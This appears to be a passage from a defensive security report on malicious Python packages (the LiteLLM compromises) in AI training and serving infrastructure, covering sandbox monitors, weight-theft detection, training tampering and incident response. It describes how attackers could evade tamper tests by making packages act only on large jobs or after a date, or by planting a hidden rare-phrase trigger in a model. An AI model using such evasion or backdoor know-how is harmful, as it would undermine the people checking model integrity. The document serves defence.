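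The researchers injected five malicious behaviours, modelled on real attacks, into every active package of five large Go programs, one package at a time. GoLeash detected 98% of the 3,265 resulting cases. Rules applied to the whole program, as in most container sandboxes, detected 32%. The table gives the extra processor time on each program and the results for one behaviour, sending system configuration to an outside server.

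| Program | Theft detected: package rules | Theft detected: whole-program rules | Extra CPU: package rules | Extra CPU: whole-program rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 99.8% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| etcd (database) | 98.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| CoreDNS (name server) | 100% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| frp (proxy) | 97.9% | 0% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| geth (blockchain) | 97.6% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Whole-program rules missed every case because the programs already read files and use the network. The 32% figure overstates how well detection works, since the malicious code that was detected happened to use a rare system feature unrelated to theft.

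GoLeash also raised no false alarms, but the researchers learned the rules and checked for false alarms on the same workload, so this is weak evidence of how it would do on other workloads. The tool can't detect data theft over a path that a package normally uses to send data, which is a serious gap for a library like LiteLLM. The result also doesn't carry over directly to Python, where a hostile package can replace functions in other packages and make its actions appear to come from them. The researchers name Java and Rust as the most likely languages to adapt it to. *Threadbox* (2025) proposes a sandbox for separate parts of one program, because existing sandboxes are hard to apply to applications such as web servers, including model gateways.

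Ali and Case built ModelShield, which loads and runs a model file in an isolated process and looks for sequences of system calls that match known attacks. On the files that Kellas and colleagues used to test PickleBall, it raised no false alarms and detected 47 of the 84 malicious files (56%). Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Another nine needed Windows or a package that wasn't installed. ModelShield therefore missed few attacks that actually ran, but monitoring can't detect an attack that doesn't run during the test.

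Looking for sequences of calls keeps the monitor's false alarms down. Ali and Case describe an earlier monitor that looked for single suspicious calls, and 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. Another monitor, DynaHug, learned normal behaviour from text-generation models and flagged all 336 files in the test. A company that trains many kinds of model on one cluster could have the same problem with any detector that looks for unusual behaviour.

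ModelShield's rule for stolen files also compares the number of bytes read with the number sent, allowing for encodings that make data larger. The October stealer sent the combined output of its 16 collection modules in encrypted form. The total would not match the size of any one file, so the rule might miss the theft.

### What the controls cost

GoLeash added 185 to 354 nanoseconds of processor time to each system call in four of the programs tested, and 1,688 in Kubernetes. At 354 nanoseconds per call, a data-loading process that makes 100,000 system calls a second would lose about 3.5% of one processor core. Most of a training job's work runs on graphics chips and involves few system calls, so GoLeash should slow it less, though the tests didn't include a training job.

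**Traffic between training machines.** Large jobs run on many machines that constantly exchange results. No proxy could keep up with this traffic, so operators usually let the machines in one job connect freely to each other and to nothing else. The firewall should enforce this separately for each job, because a rule for the whole cluster would let malware in one job reach all the others. Fast training networks often move data directly between machines' memory without a system call for each transfer, so eBPF captures little of it.

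Jobs that install packages or download models when they start will fail under a strict allowlist. An engineer may then add PyPI, GitHub and Hugging Face to the list, which removes much of the protection. It's better to do these downloads in the build job and keep approved models in an internal store. If the proxy first logs unlisted connections for a few days without blocking them, engineers can see which downloads need to move.

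### Stolen weights among large transfers

Keys are too small to trigger an alarm based on traffic volume. Weights are large, but so are the transfers that training jobs normally make. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A job that saves it every hour for 30 days writes about 100 terabytes, so one stolen copy adds 0.14%, which is well within normal variation.

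The destination of outbound traffic is a better sign of data theft than its volume, but only if the rule is specific enough. An allowlist that covers a cloud provider's entire storage service also allows storage that an attacker rents from the same provider. This is the same problem as with Hades, but the data here is far more valuable. The rule should name the company's own storage, and the cloud network should refuse credentials from any other account.

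Monitoring and capping outbound volume is much more useful on an inference server, which receives and sends mostly text. If a server normally sends 5 gigabytes a day and the firewall caps it at 15, an attacker needs at least 14 days to copy the 140-gigabyte model. That gives a security team time to notice that the server is sending three times its usual amount. The attacker could copy the model faster by compressing the weights or spreading the theft over several servers, so the cap should apply to the servers' combined traffic.

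### What monitoring reveals about tampering

Monitoring is much weaker against tampering than against theft. Gao and colleagues' package that set PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0 only changed a number in its own process's memory. That takes no system call, so eBPF records nothing. Python's audit events cover a few sensitive changes, such as replacing a function's code, but not an ordinary assignment like this one. GoLeash also excludes changes to a program's logic that don't use new system features.

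Monitoring can reveal some of the steps involved in tampering, such as a new startup hook, a job that writes to a dataset it should only read, or a second process that edits a checkpoint after the training program has saved it. The credentials in the training policy would block the last two.

**Checksums** reveal whether a file has changed since someone recorded its hash. They are useful at three points:

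- **Packages.** *EffGen* can compare the hashes of installed wheels with its lockfile when a program imports it, and log either a match or the first package that differs. Startup hooks have already run by then, and code in the same process could falsify the result, so it's safer to check the files from outside the container.
- **Datasets.** The training job can check each file against hashes recorded when the team approved the data.
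- **Checkpoints.** The job records the hash as it saves the weights, and every later program checks it before loading them. This detects changes made in storage, but if a package altered the weights before the save, the hash will faithfully match the altered weights.

**Repeated runs** can detect tampering inside the computation. A full training run won't repeat exactly, but a small one on a single graphics chip, with a fixed random seed and PyTorch's deterministic settings, often will. A team can use one to test each software update:

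1. Train a small model for a few hundred steps with the current packages, and record the error at each step and the hash of the final weights.
2. Repeat the run with the updated packages on the same type of chip.
3. If the results differ, apply the updates one at a time to find the one responsible.
4. Read that package's changes before approving it.

Two runs compared to check for tampering have to use different package versions, because runs with the same malicious package will agree and both be wrong. Harmless updates can also change the results, for instance by adding numbers in a different order, so a difference is only a reason to investigate.

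This test would probably catch a crude change such as the altered pi, provided the small model uses that value. A careful attacker could evade it by making the package act only on large jobs, or only after a certain date. A hidden response to one rare phrase would be even harder to find, because it barely affects the average error. To find it, the team would have to test the finished model's behaviour and would need some idea of what to look for.

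## Responding when an installed package proves malicious

A company that has installed a malicious package has to find every copy, isolate the affected machines, delete the malicious files, rebuild the machines, replace every secret those machines could reach, and check whether anyone has used those secrets. The order matters because malware that is still running can steal the new secrets. Speed matters too, since finding every copy can take days and the October attackers were testing stolen AWS keys after about four and a half hours.

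A team can ease this conflict by revoking keys first and replacing them later. In the first hour, it can revoke its most powerful keys, working from a machine that never had the package, and accept that some services will stop. It should then issue new keys only to machines it has already rebuilt.

### Finding every copy

The quickest way to start looking for LiteLLM is to search the stored SBOMs. Asking engineers whether they use it is a poor way to start because another tool may have installed it (The Hacker News, 2026). HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by an engineer who dealt with the March attack, also lists laptops, build machines, container images, staging and production servers, and pip's cache as places to check.

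After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts that search GitHub and GitLab job records for the malicious versions, so teams can check build machines that no longer exist.

Containers need a separate search, because in October Docker Hub served the malicious images for 57 minutes after PyPI had stopped serving the release. A server that pulled `latest` during that time still got the malware. Park (2026) reports in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* that GitHub's container registry had three affected images (`litellm`, `litellm-database` and `litellm-non_root`).

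Finding the word `latest` in a deployment file doesn't tell an auditor which image ran, as menow.fr's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* explains. The auditor has to match the launch history with the image's digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents. The malicious `litellm` image had a digest beginning `1bbcb1443bc9`, and this command looks for it among the images stored on a machine:

```
docker image ls --digests | grep 1bbcb1443bc9
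```

On Linux, the following command looks for the October files without starting Python. It should run as root so that it can read every user's files.

```
find / -path /proc -prune -o \( -name 'litellm-1.107.0.dist-info' \
  -o -name cook.pth -o -name sitecustomize.py -size 25509c \) -print
```

The size limit excludes the harmless `sitecustomize.py` that some Linux distributions ship. The exact version also matters, since Singh found the test releases 1.107.0rc1 and 1.107.0rc2 clean. The command can't recognise a wheel in pip's download cache because file names there are hashes, so it's simplest to delete that cache.

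IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM also lists `pip show litellm` as a way to check. However, this command starts Python, which would trigger the payload on an infected machine. LiteLLM adds that finding nothing does not mean the machine is safe.

### Isolating the machines

Isolating a machine means cutting its network connections, ideally while leaving it on, because its memory may hold evidence. Isolation has to come before clean-up because the October backdoor checked for new code every hour. The March payload could spread through Kubernetes, so one infected container with a usable cluster token is reason to isolate the whole cluster.

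A training job on an infected machine should stop at once, without saving a final checkpoint, because that file would be suspect anyway.

Accounts need isolating too. Jensen and Wang describe how LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident the attacker had not touched. This halts all development, but it is much faster than working out which accounts are safe.

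### Removing the files and rebuilding

Replacing the malicious release with the last clean one by running `pip install litellm==1.106.2` would have restarted the malware in October, because pip runs on Python, which triggers the startup hooks. The stealer's marker could stop it from collecting the same data twice, according to ITmedia, but the backdoor would still restart.

The clean-up for October goes like this:

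1. Copy the disk, so that investigators can still examine the malware.
2. Delete `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and the malicious `sitecustomize.py` with `rm` or another tool that doesn't use Python.
3. Stop the background process that uses the lock file `/tmp/remote_code_loader.lock`.
4. Discard the environment and build a new one from a clean image.

The March release left different traces. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* lists `~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py`, the service that ran it, and the files `/tmp/pglog` and `/tmp/.pg_state`.

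Deleting the known files is only a stopgap, because both payloads could fetch further code and no published list can cover everything they might have left behind. According to Help Net Security, Sonatype's researchers said after March that rebuilding from a known clean state may be the safest course in many cases. The rebuild must ignore Docker's cached layers, for instance with `docker build --no-cache --pull`, or Docker may reuse the layer in which pip installed the malware.

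The safe version may also need replacing soon. LiteLLM told users to pin 1.106.2 or another earlier release, but it was already sending enterprise customers a fix for a vulnerability it planned to disclose on 27 October. Public users therefore had to recheck their version within a week.

### Replacing keys all at once

The secrets to replace include more than those in the settings of the program that installed the package. Park reports that the October stealer read the environment variables of every process it had permission to read, which on a shared machine can include other teams' programs. It also requested the machine's temporary credentials from the cloud provider. On a gateway, the secrets to replace include every provider key in the database, the master key, the virtual keys issued to users and the database password.

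Two companies made mistakes when replacing credentials in 2026, and both mistakes led to a malicious release. Aqua Security replaced Trivy's credentials over a few days instead of all at once. If an attacker holds a token that can read a pipeline's secrets, and the team replaces nine other secrets on Monday but doesn't replace that token until Wednesday, the attacker can copy the nine new secrets on Tuesday.

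LiteLLM failed to revoke a master key that its staff had exposed on 27 May, and the attacker used it 136 days later. After that, revoking the key would not have been enough, because the attacker also held a GitHub owner's token.

A replacement procedure that avoids both mistakes has five steps:

1. List what each infected machine could reach, and what each of those secrets opens in turn.
2. Revoke the credentials that can read or create others, such as owners' accounts and access to secret stores.
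3. Revoke the rest in the same session, even if services stop.
4. Issue new credentials to rebuilt machines only.
5. Try every old key, and close the incident only when all of them fail.

On AWS, temporary credentials already issued for a role keep working until they expire, unless an administrator revokes the role's active sessions.

In October, LiteLLM believed it had traced every token the attacker could have accessed. It still decided to revoke every token for every internal system and outside platform. That is the safer choice when the attacker has deleted some of the logs, as happened here.

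### Looking for later use of the keys

Replacing a key stops further use but doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. After March, Wiz saw attackers check stolen secrets and then use them to explore AWS accounts, abuse GitHub workflows, run commands inside containers and take more data. In some cases they began exploring within 24 hours, according to Assured Intelligence (2026). Ben Read of Wiz told the publication that the biggest mistake is to treat such an incident as "just a bad package version".

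The October attackers moved faster and began testing stolen credentials after four and a half hours. Help Net Security counts that time from the theft, while Martin counts it from the upload of the release. Martin's count puts the start of testing at about 16:10 UTC, less than two hours after the last malicious image was removed. By either count, a team that waited until the next morning to revoke its AWS keys was too late.

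| Log | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Cloud audit log (CloudTrail on AWS) | Lists of users, roles or access keys, requests to AI models, calls from unfamiliar addresses |
| GitHub audit log | Changed workflows, unknown branches, deleted run records |
| Model providers' usage reports | Spending at odd hours, or on keys that were idle |
| Proxy and name-server logs | `models.litellm.cloud` (March) and `www.litellm.dev` (October) |
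| Kubernetes records | Privileged containers that nobody on the team created |

CloudTrail can also help to date the theft. The October stealer tested AWS credentials from the victim's own machine by calling `GetCallerIdentity`, so an unexplained call of that name from a company server is a clue. Network captures are less useful because the malware encrypted what it sent. An investigator can see that data left but not which keys were in it, so the team has to assume the attackers have them all.

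### What the March theft led to

The best evidence of the March attack's reach is the 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data that Hudson Rock (2026) described on 12 August. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, an average of 48 per domain. CybelAngel, a second security company that examined the data, describes the dumps in *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* as unencrypted copies of the settings of running jobs.

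The figure of 2,488 could undercount or overcount LiteLLM's victims. It could be too low because many dumps contain no email address, domain or machine name, according to GitGuardian (2026), a company that searches for leaked secrets. Nobody can warn the organisations those dumps came from. The figure could be too high because some of the data probably came from Trivy or other parts of the campaign, as SOCRadar reports that the collection began days before the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. CyberInsider (2026) calls the data "allegedly stolen", which is sensible caution about an archive from criminals, though two companies have now examined it.

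A domain in the archive shows that secrets leaked, not that anyone used them. The evidence of use is thinner:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of malicious releases | About 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Organisations traced in stolen data | 2,488 domains | None published |
| Stolen keys tested | Yes | Yes |
| Keys used to go further | AWS exploration, workflow abuse, further theft | Lists of users, roles and keys in a few environments |
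| Victims confirming a breach | First by 1 April | None by 26 October |

The 1 April date comes from OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), which covers the whole campaign. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* links six well-known breaches to the LiteLLM and Trivy attacks, but it reconstructs the paths the attackers "likely" used, so these links are weaker evidence than a victim's own statement. The lack of confirmations for October is also weak evidence of safety, because the count was only five days old and companies often take months to disclose a breach. Australian police have since charged two alleged TeamPCP members, but other people already have copies of the archive.

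### Which models and datasets to trust

The published advice on both attacks deals mainly with credentials, and neither LiteLLM payload is known to have altered a model. But intruders do change code on AI servers. Microsoft (2026) describes a compromise of RAGFlow, software that answers questions from a company's documents, in which the intruders modified the application and planted a Python hook where the application handles model credentials. They probably came in through an exposed service, but the October backdoor would have let an attacker do similar things.

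A team first has to determine the period in which an attacker could have had access. It starts when the package could first have run and ends when the team isolated the machine, which may be days after PyPI removed the release. For stored files, the period lasts until the team revoked the last stolen storage key, since the attacker could have used that key from anywhere.

Files created before the malicious package was installed are safe if their hashes match a record made before the installation and kept elsewhere. Modification dates are not reliable evidence, because malware can change them.

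**Datasets written while the package was installed** are often easy to check. The team can repeat the processing from the raw data on a clean machine and compare the results, which should be identical if the processing involves no randomness. Data that came through an infected gateway is harder to check. Many teams use one model's answers to train another, and a hostile gateway could have changed those answers on the way. Asking the model again gives different text, so the team can't check the answers by comparison, and it is usually better to discard the data.

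**Checkpoints written during the infection** have no clean version to compare with, so the team should go back to the last checkpoint from before it and continue on rebuilt machines. On a 30-day run, the team loses six hours of training if it finds the infection after six hours, and a third of the run if it takes ten days. Until the team has deleted the suspect checkpoints, nobody should load them outside a sandbox, because an attacker may have replaced one with a pickle that runs code.

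Container images and evaluation results from the period are suspect too, and the team should produce them again.

How far to go depends on what the malware could do on that machine:

| Situation | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| The package never ran on the run's machines, and no stolen key could write to its storage | Trust the run |
| A stolen key could write to the storage, but all hashes match a separate record | Trust the run |
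| The package ran in training, but the firewall refused every outside connection | Return to the earlier checkpoint if that is cheap. Otherwise continue, if analysts have read the whole payload and found no tampering |
| The package ran in training with open internet access | Discard everything from the period |
| Nobody can tell when the package arrived | Retrain if the model matters, or restrict its use |

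The fourth row is strict, considering that attackers have so far wanted keys. Socket found the October backdoor's GitHub file empty, so the backdoor may never have downloaded anything, but Socket's published check covers only one day. Repeating a few hours of training is worth it to remove the doubt, but scrapping a finished model that cost millions is a harder decision. A team might reasonably keep such a model for low-risk uses and test it heavily before allowing other uses.

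### Records to keep beforehand

A team can't create these records after an attack, and most of the steps above fail without them:

- **What ran where.** A dated inventory for every build and start, with the digest of each container image and the package mirror's download log.
- **What each credential opens.** An owner for each one, the date of its last replacement, and instructions for revoking it.
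- **Logs kept for at least a year,** in an account that the logged machines can't change. CloudTrail's free event history covers 90 days. A company that learned on 12 August that it was in the archive could have looked back only to mid-May, long after the March theft.
- **Hashes of datasets and checkpoints,** with the packages, machines and data behind each checkpoint. The storage should keep old versions that a training job can't delete.
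- **Who can act at night.** LiteLLM's bad images stayed on Docker Hub until staff had woken the people with access.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* recommends rehearsing the response, including isolation, key replacement and log review. A useful rehearsal for an AI company is to pick a package at random, pretend that yesterday's version was malicious, and time how long it takes to name every machine that ran it and every checkpoint those machines wrote.
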